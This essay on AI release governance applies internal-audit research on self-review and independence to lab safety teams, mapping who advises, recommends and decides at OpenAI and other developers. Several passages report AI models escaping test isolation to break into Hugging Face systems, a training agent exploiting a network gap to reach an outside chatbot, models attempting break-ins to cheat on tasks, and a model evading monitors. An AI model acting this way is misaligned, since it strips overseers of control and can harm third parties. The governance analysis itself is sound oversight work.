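# Can a safety team both advise on an AI model and approve its release? What research on internal auditors and controllers implies

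## Advising a project and approving it: the two roles

In many organisations, the people who check a project also help to run it. One example is the project accountant, who works on a single project, such as a new railway line or a bank's new software, instead of on the whole company's books. The project accountant tells the business how the project is doing, including when the news is bad, and advises the project team on how its choices will affect the budget. *Why your finance team might cut your project budget*, an article for practitioners from Project Accounting Australia, calls these roles "Gatekeeper" and "Advisor".

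A gatekeeper is a person or team whose report or approval decides whether a project may go ahead. An adviser is a person or team that helps the builders make decisions and improve their work. Anyone who does both for the same project has a dual role. Controllers have a dual role because they are accountants placed in a business unit or project to support the local managers and report on them to head office. Internal auditors also have a dual role because they work inside a company, assess its risk management and controls for the board, and advise the managers they assess.

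Safety teams at AI labs are a newer case. They help the builders make a model safe, and often the same people then judge whether the company may release it. The release sign-off is the formal decision that a model may be deployed, inside the company or to the public. Auditors and controllers have had dual roles for decades, and researchers have studied auditors' independence in experiments and surveys. The findings from this research may help anyone who has to design a release sign-off or decide how far to trust one.

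### Assurance and advice in internal auditing

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, sets written rules for internal auditors' dual role. It currently defines internal auditing as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that should add value and improve how an organisation works (*Glossary Comparison*, 2024). The 2017 definition used "assurance and consulting" instead, but the change makes little difference because the new glossary gives "consulting services" as another name for advisory services.

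Assurance is an auditor's assessment of someone else's work, made for a third party such as the board. The auditor compares the work with set criteria and states a conclusion the board can rely on. Consulting is advice that an auditor gives to managers at their request. The auditor might comment on the design of a new system, train staff, or lead a discussion of risks. The managers still make the decisions, because the auditor must not take on management responsibility.

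Advising and approving are hard to combine. Salah (2025), in *On the Frontlines*, describes the problem from the perspective of a company's head of audit. Managers ask auditors to join steering committees and help design controls, and the more auditors do this, the harder they find it to assess the same controls later. Boards generally want auditors who speak up, while some managers prefer a "business friendly" audit team. This is one practitioner's opinion, but researchers have also run experiments on how people review their own advice.

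The IIA nevertheless allows one team to do both. Its practice guide *Independence and Objectivity* (2011) says that consulting does not in itself compromise an auditor, provided that the auditor only advises. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if the auditor gives assurance on an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months. Earlier advice does not create this presumption, but the head of audit must confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and must choose the staff for the new assessment with that in mind.

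There is also a good reason to keep assurance and advice close together. In its 2020 paper on the three lines model, the IIA pointed out that regular contact with managers teaches auditors how the organisation works, which improves both their assurance and their advice. An auditor who avoids the builders may be free of their influence but may not know where to look for problems.

### Independence and objectivity

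Independence and objectivity are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Independence is an organisational position free of conditions that threaten unbiased judgment, and objectivity is the unbiased state of mind that independence is meant to protect. An outsider can check independence by asking whom the auditors report to, who sets their budget and who can dismiss them. Objectivity is much harder to see, and the IIA accepts in its 2011 guide that independence is easier to gauge and safeguard.

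An auditor can have independence without objectivity, or the reverse. An auditor who reports directly to the board and has a budget that managers cannot change is independent, but may still soften a report on a department run by an old friend. A fair-minded auditor who works in the controller's department and reports to the controller may judge the neighbouring finance offices objectively, but is not independent, because the controller may narrow the audit or hold back its findings.

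Such interference is common, at least by auditors' own account. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015) reports on a survey of 494 heads of audit by the IIA's research foundation. More than half of the North American respondents said they had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told to stay out of a high-risk area. Some may have refused, so these figures don't measure how often auditors filed false reports.

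The distinction matters when designing a release sign-off because a company can create independence through rules about reporting lines, budgets and pay, but it cannot order people to be open-minded. Instead, it has to address the things known to make people less open-minded.

### Seven threats to objectivity

*Independence and Objectivity* (Boritz, Chang and colleagues, 2001), a framework for internal auditors published by the IIA's research foundation, sets out seven such threats. The 2011 guide describes each of them for auditors. The safety-team examples below are invented.

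| Threat | How it arises | Illustration from a safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The reviewer judges work that they did, designed or recommended. | An engineer who proposed a filter for dangerous requests later judges whether the filter is good enough. |
| Social pressure | Other people expect a particular answer. | Everyone at the launch meeting thinks the model is ready, and one tester has a worrying result. |
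| Economic interest | The reviewer's pay, shares or job may depend on the result. | A reviewer owns company shares that will probably rise if the model comes out on time. |
| Personal relationship | The reviewer is a close friend or relative of someone under review. | The lead reviewer is married to the head of the training team. |
| Familiarity | Long acquaintance makes the reviewer too sympathetic, or too quick to prejudge. | After four releases with the same builders, a reviewer only skims their test results. |
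| Cultural bias | Prejudice about nationality, race or gender colours the judgment. | Reviewers at headquarters are harsher on a foreign office's work than on their neighbours' work. |
| Cognitive bias | The reviewer's role shapes how they read the evidence, without their noticing. | Someone who has spent months fixing a model reads an unclear test result as a success. |

The 2011 guide adds two more, intimidation and advocacy. Intimidation covers real or perceived threats and coercion, such as a hint that a negative report will end a career. Advocacy arises when an auditor has argued so strongly for or against the people under review that the auditor may no longer be able to assess them fairly.

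These threats do not always push towards approval. An auditor who remembers a department's old failures may condemn its new work before examining it, and one who believes regulators expect a certain number of findings may go looking for them. A safety team could similarly hold back a sound model because its members feel they have to find a problem.

Several threats can arise at once. The guide gives the example of control self-assessment, a workshop in which an auditor helps staff examine the weaknesses of their own controls. If the same auditor later reviews those controls, self-review is the most obvious threat, but there are others. The staff spoke frankly, so a harsh report may feel like a breach of their trust. The auditor may have made friends among them, and may still be trying to help them when reading the evidence. A safety team that asks builders to be open about a model's weak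 points and then rules on its release is in much the same situation. Replacing only the engineer who designed a safeguard would deal with the self-review but might leave the other threats in place.

### The three lines model

The IIA's three lines model is a common way to sort these roles. The current version dates from 8 July 2026 and replaces the earlier position paper, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Norman Marks quotes its wording in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*. Management, the first line, "owns and manages risks", and must design the controls and keep them working. Second-line roles "provide specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" to the first line. The third line, internal audit, gives independent and objective assurance on how well the first two lines are working, and may also advise as long as it takes on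 no management responsibility.

Marks, who writes on risk and governance, finds the second line too broad. Information security staff, for example, both operate controls and challenge other people's, so they seem to belong in two lines. Marks treats the supportive wording as new, but the 2020 paper already had nearly the same phrase. In that paper, the IIA wrote that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because they support and challenge managers as part of the managers' own decisions. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, summarises the 2026 version as calling for enough organisational separation for the second line to notice patterns and emerging risks. This is much less than the independence the IIA expects of auditors.

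In these terms, a safety engineer who builds a filter does first-line work, and one who tests the filter and argues with its builders does second-line work. The 2020 paper described the lines as roles, not departments, and allowed one team, or even one person, to hold roles in both of the first two lines. So the model can be used to identify a dual role but not to rule one out.

Neither engineer is an internal auditor. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that companies building the most capable models also need internal audit, a third line that tells the board whether their risk management works. The auditors would examine the release process but not run it. Schuett also warns that senior managers can capture the audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, include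 release gates and the controls on overrides among the things auditors could assess. An override is a decision by senior managers to go against the gatekeeper's recommendation.

### How a model reaches release

Labs divide the work in different ways, but the tests and controls that Gomez and colleagues discuss suggest a rough order of four steps.

1. **Capability tests.** Staff find out whether the model could seriously help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it might act dangerously on its own. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework. This is mostly judging, although the results also go back to the builders as advice on what to change.

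2. **Safeguards.** A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protection. The builders may train it to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful content), restrict and monitor access, and guard the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to copy it. Here safety staff mostly advise, and sometimes they build the safeguard themselves.

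3. **Report.** Staff gather the evidence and say what they conclude from it. The report may take the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This is judging again, and some of what the authors judge may be safeguards that they recommended during the previous step.

4. **Decision.** Someone with the authority to do so grants the release sign-off, refuses it or attaches conditions. Safety staff may make this decision, recommend it or only supply the report. Senior managers may have the power to override them.

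The change of role between the second step and the third matters more because assessing safeguards requires judgment. Gomez and colleagues note that classifiers and refusals let some harmful cases through, and that a favourable assessment loses value as attackers find new techniques. Somebody has to decide how many misses are acceptable and how long a result remains valid. A reviewer who leans slightly towards the builders, or against them, can let that bias affect both decisions without misstating any numbers.

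The steps also repeat. A model can need more than one sign-off because a company's own staff may use it before the public does. Gomez and colleagues find that outside assessments largely miss the risks of this internal use. They also cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that major models came out roughly every 110 days. Few specialists can assess such models, so the people best able to judge a model are often the people whose advice its builders most want. Soon after one sign-off, the builders will want their advice again for the next model.

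Anyone designing a release sign-off must therefore decide whether the same people can both advise on a model and approve it. If they cannot, the company must decide what to separate: the individuals, the teams, the times when they do each job, or the managers they report to.

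## Establish who advises, who recommends and who decides on a release

A company that wants to separate advice from approval must first find out who does each job now. Asking who did each piece of the work on one release is more reliable than going by job titles. A "safety lead" may design filters, write the final report or do both, and a "review board" may have no power to refuse anything.

### How to map a sign-off

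1. Choose one model and one decision. Use by staff and release to the public need separate maps, because different people may make the two decisions.
2. List everyone who had a part in the decision, including senior managers and the board.
3. Record which of seven things each of them does: design safeguards, run tests, write the report, recommend, decide, overrule the decision, or halt the work.
4. Copy the exact verb from the company's rules, with the date of the rules. A committee that "may review" a release has less power than one that "approves" it.
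5. Compare the rules with what happened at a real release. Where the company says only "we decided", leave the name blank, because a guess would hide the gap.
6. Ask staff to fill in the blanks, then look for anyone who both designed safeguards and judged them.

People easily confuse the power to overrule with the power to halt. An engineer on night duty may be able to stop a training run within minutes but have no say over the release, while a board may be able to cancel the release but have no quick way to stop a run. A map of decision rights should show who holds each power.

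### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI makes a good first case because it publishes its approval rules in some detail, mainly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The version of 15 April 2025 appears to be the newest published.

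Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, who judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group may first ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report covering the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains.

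The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. It sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the CEO or someone the CEO designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to an earlier report by The Decoder, the committee and the full board can also act together to delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with a safety concern.

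| Person or body | Designs safeguards | Runs tests | Writes the report | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule | Can halt a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (OpenAI does not name the team) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Safety Advisory Group | Suggests stronger ones | Asks for more | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| CEO or designate | Provides the resources | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, the advisory group | Yes |
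| Safety and Security Committee | No | No | No | No | No | Reviews decisions | Can delay it |
| Board | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, the CEO | Yes |

The advisory group has limited power over a release. The CEO or a designate appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew, and the chair settles any disagreement. OpenAI states in the framework that leadership can also decide without the group, and that the group cannot "filibuster".

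The group does make the final decision on some earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, decides in doubtful cases whether the framework applies to a model, and chooses when to ask for deeper tests. These decisions affect what evidence the CEO sees, so a map that recorded only the final recommendation would understate the group's influence.

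The table also gives the group both an advisory and an approval role. Its members may tell the builders which safeguards to add and later judge whether those safeguards are good enough. They do not build anything, so their dual role is less of a problem than that of an engineer who reviews a filter they built.

### Who writes the reports

OpenAI does not specify in the framework who writes the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. The obvious candidate was its Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes that team as both assessing whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designing safeguards to contain them.

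It is less clear who does this work now. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

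According to both accounts, responsibility is now divided by subject. A map of roles should have a separate row for each subject, because the person who leads the work on cyberattacks may both design and test safeguards, while the biology group may have divided those jobs. Neither account makes clear whether any of these leaders writes the reports that go to the advisory group.

### What the board's committee has done

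Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often asked for information or more data before a final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy site that follows OpenAI's restructuring, treats the testimony as limited evidence that the committee has exercised its authority to delay releases.

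Kolter used the word "requested", so it is unclear what would have happened if the CEO had said no. His testimony is still better evidence of the committee's role than the rules are. The framework lets the committee review decisions "as necessary", which might mean seldom or never, while Kolter described a committee that regularly asks questions before a model is released.

Senior managers brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, The Decoder reported, and OpenAI has said that representatives of the safety and security teams will also meet it regularly. A map should record who attends these briefings, because if the committee hears only from the managers who want to release a model, it will have only their evidence when it reviews their decision.

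Staff may also know of bodies that the published rules leave out. Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until it dismissed them. The following week, they addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three bodies that they regarded as responsible for overseeing safety: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. The council has no part in the Preparedness Framework's chain of approval. It may have no say over releases, but someone mapping how the company approves them should ask whether it does.

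### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It did not change the chain of approval for releases, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on the advisory group, the CEO and the board for details.

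The new framework adds the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, as an overseer of the most serious risks for EU purposes. OpenAI does not say whether this board could stop a release in Europe that the CEO had approved. OpenAI also promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might fail, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations. The CEO could still go against the group, but an auditor should have a written justification to read.

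The two frameworks also define danger differently. The 2026 document covers risks that include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, far below the level in the Preparedness Framework. A model could therefore fall under one framework's rules but not the other's, so anyone drawing a map should note which framework it follows.

OpenAI made larger changes after an accident in July 2026. OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes OpenAI's response. When automated monitors find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they now alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot confirm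 within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule puts named teams in the "halt" column, though only for work in progress. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's later safety document, describes an incident on 20 September in which an AI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff did not stop the work until two and a half hours after that. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, the pause came late. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

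OpenAI has since built a central control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. For the map, the speed matters less than who may give the order and whether that person needs a manager's permission first.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that staff should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework. Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the letter from the dismissed employees, had helped lead the work.

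The change that most affected who advises, recommends and decides came on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the reviewers look at both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

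The review before staff use deserves as much attention as the one before public release. When staff start using a model, it leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI describes this as a large change in the danger. If the advisory group only "may" check a decision, some models could pass from research to staff use without the group seeing them. Anyone mapping these roles at OpenAI today would need to find out who carries out each review and which reviews go to the group.

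The November changes also let the advisory group decide whether OpenAI publishes some safety incidents. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and if people disagree, the group decides. The group still only makes recommendations about releasing models.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a formal share in release decisions. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the CEO together decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards, whether the safeguards were sufficient and whether the model could be released. Before acting on a decision to proceed, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. The officer also received reports of breaches and oversaw how the company carried out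 the policy.

This officer decided jointly with the CEO, and so had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, which makes recommendations. The post could go to someone involved in the research, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A map of who advises, recommends and decides should therefore list each person's other jobs next to their role in the sign-off.

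Google DeepMind was less specific about who decides. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached one of the framework's danger levels could go on general release only after an appropriate governance body found its safety case adequate. The company gave several internal councils as examples but did not specify which would rule on a given model. Both companies revise these documents often, so anyone mapping these roles at either company should start from the version in force on the day of the release.

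Many developers publish less than this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit, which Schuett recommends for these companies.

These scores rate what companies have written down. A company with a zero may still have a capable person who reviews every release, but outsiders could not find out who that person is or whether the CEO is allowed to ignore them. Only the company's staff could fill in most of its map.

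### One release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good test of how much the public can learn about a model's approval. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the company published several accounts of its decisions as it made them.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgment. A model has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI tightened its security and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

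The Preparedness Framework has a stricter rule for this situation, under which OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. No such standard appears in the April 2025 version, where OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. In August it promised to revise the framework, but meanwhile it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model.

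By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release and now believed the safeguards were sufficient. The safeguards had to prevent attackers from misusing the model and stop the model from taking unauthorised action by itself. OpenAI did not say who had set these requirements. It may have adopted an unpublished internal standard or judged the safeguards case by case.

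Some of the evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests without its usual safeguards, in which it gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

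However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was relying on monitoring as one of its safeguards. Test scores could not settle whether better refusals and better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring, so somebody had to decide.

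OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it within days. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The table compares the person or body responsible for each step under the Preparedness Framework with the one that OpenAI named in its announcements.

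| Date in 2026 | Step | Responsible under the framework | Named in the announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Concluding that Astra might be at the Critical threshold | Safety Advisory Group | "We" |
| 7 August | Pausing some of the work on Astra | CEO or designate | "We" |
| 18 August | Pausing an activity after a serious alert | Nobody specified | Safety, security and research teams |
| 28 August | Restarting a large training run | CEO or designate | "We" |
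| 1 September | Placing Astra at the Critical threshold | Safety Advisory Group | "We" |
| 1 September | Finding the safeguards sufficient | Safety Advisory Group | "We" |
| 3 September | Releasing the model | CEO or designate | "We" |

OpenAI named particular teams for only one step, a standing rule about alerts. It used "we" for every judgment about Astra itself. None of these four announcements mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

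The last column does not follow from the one before it. The advisory group is supposed to assess the safeguards, but leadership may decide without the group. We cannot tell from the rules alone whether leadership did so for Astra, or whether the group assessed Astra's safeguards, recommended release, asked for more time or attached conditions that the CEO dropped.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, describes a "blocking" test of the model's behaviour in its section on internal use. Astra-based models had to pass this test before staff could use them widely as coding agents. The section does not state who set the pass mark or who could lift the block. A test like this can block a model's use, but whoever chooses the pass mark has much of the power over that decision.

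OpenAI also revised the card on 9 September, after the release, to add more about the limits of its behaviour tests, including a warning that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. The approvers may have known this already. To find out, an auditor would need the report as it stood on the day of the decision, so a company should keep a dated copy of whatever its approvers read.

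OpenAI employees can find out more than outsiders can about who advised, recommended and decided on a release. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company must document its reports to the advisory group, the group's decision and the reasons for it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. An employee could therefore learn what the group recommended for Astra and compare it with what the CEO did.

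## Find where reviewers judge their own advice

A map of decision rights may show that the same person advises the builders on how to make the model safe and then judges whether it is safe enough. Even if that person is honest, they may miss a flaw in a safeguard they recommended, or notice it and think it less serious than an outsider would.

A self-review threat arises when reviewers have to judge their own advice. For example, a safety engineer might advise the builders of a new model to add a filter that blocks questions about making nerve agents, and two months later have to judge whether the filter is good enough for release.

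### How advice can bias a later review

The engineer may be committed to the filter because they chose it over other safeguards, and perhaps defended it to colleagues who wanted to retrain the model instead. Finding it inadequate would mean admitting that they chose badly. Psychologists call the tendency to stick with a choice despite new evidence against it "escalation of commitment". If the filter misses 4% of dangerous questions, the engineer may feel that 4% is about as good as filters get. Someone with no stake in the filter might instead work out how many dangerous answers that means in a month.

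The engineer may also miss differences between what they recommended and what the builders made. Suppose they recommended checking both the user's question and the model's answer, but the builders ran short of time and only built the check on the question. The engineer may skim the description of the finished system and assume from memory that it checks answers too, while a reviewer who didn't know the design would have to read the description.

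Third, the engineer may have taken the builders' side. After two months of working towards the same launch, the engineer may want it to happen. This bias could affect their view of the whole model, including parts they gave no advice on.

Having someone else review the filter would deal with the problems of commitment and memory, but an engineer who has taken the builders' side should not review any of their work.

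### Auditors who helped design the controls

In accounting, a control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors and fraud, such as requiring two people to sign every large payment. Internal auditors sometimes test controls they helped design. *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors* (Plumlee, 1985) examined how memory and bias affect auditors' objectivity. *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships* (Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker, 2025) reviews 77 studies of internal auditors and risk management. It describes the problem in Plumlee's work as escalation of commitment, meaning that auditors who had advised on the design of controls did not properly assess whether those controls worked.

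Church and Schneider (1992), in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design*, also asked whether helping to design controls impairs objectivity. Nkansa and colleagues cite this study and Plumlee's as sources of concern that the line between auditors and managers can blur. Their review does not give the size of the bias in either experiment, so the experiments are a reason to look for self-review in a release process, but not a basis for estimating how much it would distort a decision.

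Few researchers seem to have repeated this kind of test. The Japanese review *内部監査人の独立性・客観性に関する実験研究と測定尺度の再検討* (湯下, 2026) found eleven experiments on internal auditors' independence or objectivity in a search of English-language articles from 1999 to 2024. None of the eleven had auditors review a control they had advised on. Most were about other matters, such as outsourcing, reporting lines and the use of internal audit as a training ground for managers. The search required a word such as "objectivity" in the title, so it missed at least one relevant experiment, published in 2018.

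### Auditors who advised a buyer or a seller

Other researchers tested whether auditors take the side of the company they advise. They used the sale of a company, where part of the price depends on the goods in the warehouse. If some of the goods are obsolete, the accounts should show a lower value for them, which accountants call a write-down. The buyer wants a write-down because it supports a lower price, and the seller wants to avoid one. The goods are the same for both sides, so if the buyer's auditors see more obsolescence than the seller's, the side they advise has affected their judgment.

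In 2000, Brody and Lowe studied whether internal auditors who act as consultants see their job as giving managers objective feedback or as finding the answer that suits the company. The auditors' judgments depended on whether their company was buying or selling, and Brody and Lowe concluded that internal auditors are likely to take the position that best serves their employer.

Ahlawat and Lowe ran a similar experiment in 2004 and also compared in-house auditors with outsourced ones. As 湯下 describes it, the participants were 66 practising members of the IIA with an average of just over five years in internal audit. Thirty-five worked in-house at one of three companies, and 31 worked for Big Four accounting firms that supplied internal audit to clients. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the buyer or the seller, and told them that their employer or client was worried about what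 obsolete stock might do to its bargaining position. The participants then marked on a line from 0% to 100% how likely it was that the stock had an obsolescence problem, and how likely they were to propose a write-down.

The side that auditors were advising strongly influenced their answers, and it mattered much less whether they were employees or came from an outside firm. Nkansa and colleagues add that the outside auditors favoured their side less strongly, but the study split 66 people into four groups of only about 16, too few to measure that difference well. Still, both kinds of auditor favoured the side they were advising, so a lab should not assume that outside consultants will be neutral about a model they have helped to improve.

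Brody, Haynes and White (2014), in *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity*, later gave the same kind of problem to both internal and external auditors. External auditors work for accounting firms and give an opinion on a company's accounts for its shareholders and other outsiders. They thought obsolete stock was just as likely when they advised the buyer as when they advised the seller. The internal auditors thought it was more likely when they advised the buyer.

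The outside auditors in the 2004 experiment also took sides, so being an outsider does not guarantee objectivity. They came from the same kind of firm as many external auditors, but they were doing internal audit work for a client. An auditor's role may therefore matter more than their employer. Audit reforms in the intervening years may also have made external auditors more careful, a possibility Brody and colleagues set out to investigate. They tested the two professions in separate experiments, and researchers cannot assign people to a profession at random, so we cannot tell from the results which explanation is right.

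These experiments are also an imperfect stand-in for a release sign-off. None of the auditors had designed anything, so they had no earlier choice to defend and no plan to misremember. In Ahlawat and Lowe's version, they knew what their employer was worried about, and some may have been responding to pressure from managers. People expect an adviser to take sides in a negotiation, and nobody asked these auditors to give the board an independent opinion afterwards. Brody and colleagues warned that external auditors may rely too much on internal auditors' work *if* the lack of objectivity carries over from consulting to assurance.

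In the 2014 experiment, the internal auditors' estimates of how likely stock was to be obsolete changed with the side they were on. This result is harder to dismiss because the likelihood is a question of fact, whereas an adviser who proposes whatever helps the client may only be doing their job. A safety engineer might similarly give a lower estimate of the chance that a model could help with an attack, without deciding to argue for its release.

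Burt, who ran two experiments on internal auditors for a research project that the IIA has summarised, attributes this kind of bias to group membership. Being an insider has some benefits for auditors, but it can also make them less objective about their own group. Burt suggests that auditors need to switch from thinking as an "insider" to thinking as an "auditor" when they assess what they have learned, and that reminding them of their profession may help. Burt cites work from 1989 in which IIA members resisted threats to their objectivity when researchers drew attention to their membership.

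### When the weakness is in the auditor's own advice

*Do Consulting Services Performed by Internal Auditors Influence Their Subsequent Assessments* (Gramling, Schneider and Bhaskar, 2018) examined a situation closer to the one at a lab. The participants were internal auditors helping managers assess a company's controls over its financial reports. They learned of a deficiency in a control and had to decide whether it was a material weakness, roughly a flaw bad enough to let a serious error in the accounts go unnoticed. In some versions of the case, they had already done consulting work for the company.

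Auditors who had consulted were less likely than the others to call the deficiency a material weakness if it was directly related to their consulting. Their consulting made no clear difference if the deficiency was not directly related to it.

The auditors were lenient only about their own work. This fits commitment better than siding with the managers, which should have made them lenient about both kinds of deficiency. Memory is a less likely explanation, because somebody had already identified the deficiency and the auditors only had to decide how serious it was.

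Much of a release decision has this form, because someone has to decide how many misses to accept from a filter. Checking a reviewer's figures for mistakes would not reveal this kind of leniency.

Gramling and colleagues suggest that auditors who have done consulting work might limit the assurance they give on matters more directly related to it. For a lab, this would mean excluding reviewers from judging the safeguards they advised on rather than the whole release, which would let a small team keep using its specialists.

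However, the experiment only weakly supports such a narrow rule. Gramling and colleagues call their result "some evidence" and acknowledge that their samples were relatively small. A rather high share of participants also failed the manipulation checks, which are questions that test whether people noticed the details the researchers had varied. Auditors who did not notice that they had supposedly consulted could hardly be biased by it. With groups this small, the experiment could also have missed a small bias about unrelated deficiencies.

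A model's safeguards are also hard to review separately. Suppose the engineer who recommended the filter doesn't review it, but does review the system that monitors users' accounts. The monitoring has to catch whatever the filter misses. To decide whether the monitoring is sufficient, the engineer has to consider how many dangerous questions get through the filter and how much harm they could do, which means judging the filter.

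### Reporting a failure in one's own procedures

A reviewer may also have to report that something they recommended has failed. De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (2009), in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, asked 117 certified internal auditors in Australia about such a case. Enterprise risk management is a company-wide process for finding risks and deciding how to handle them. Internal auditors check this process, and some also help run it.

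The participants read about Tim, the chief internal auditor of a fictional construction company. One of Tim's staff discovers a serious breakdown in the company's risk procedures. The breakdown isn't financial, so the external auditors are unlikely to notice it, and it could affect the performance assessments of the people involved. Company policy requires Tim to write a special report to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees auditing, but he could instead fix the procedures quietly.

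In one version, Tim had only checked the risk management process. In the other, Tim had also promoted it, imposed procedures and made decisions about how to respond to risks. The researchers also varied how effective the audit committee was and how closely it worked with internal audit. Participants rated how likely Tim was to report the breakdown, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely). These were the average ratings:

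| | Tim heavily involved in risk management | Tim only checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger audit committee relationship | 5.32 | 7.11 |
| Weaker audit committee relationship | 5.06 | 7.30 |
| All participants | 5.17 | 7.19 |

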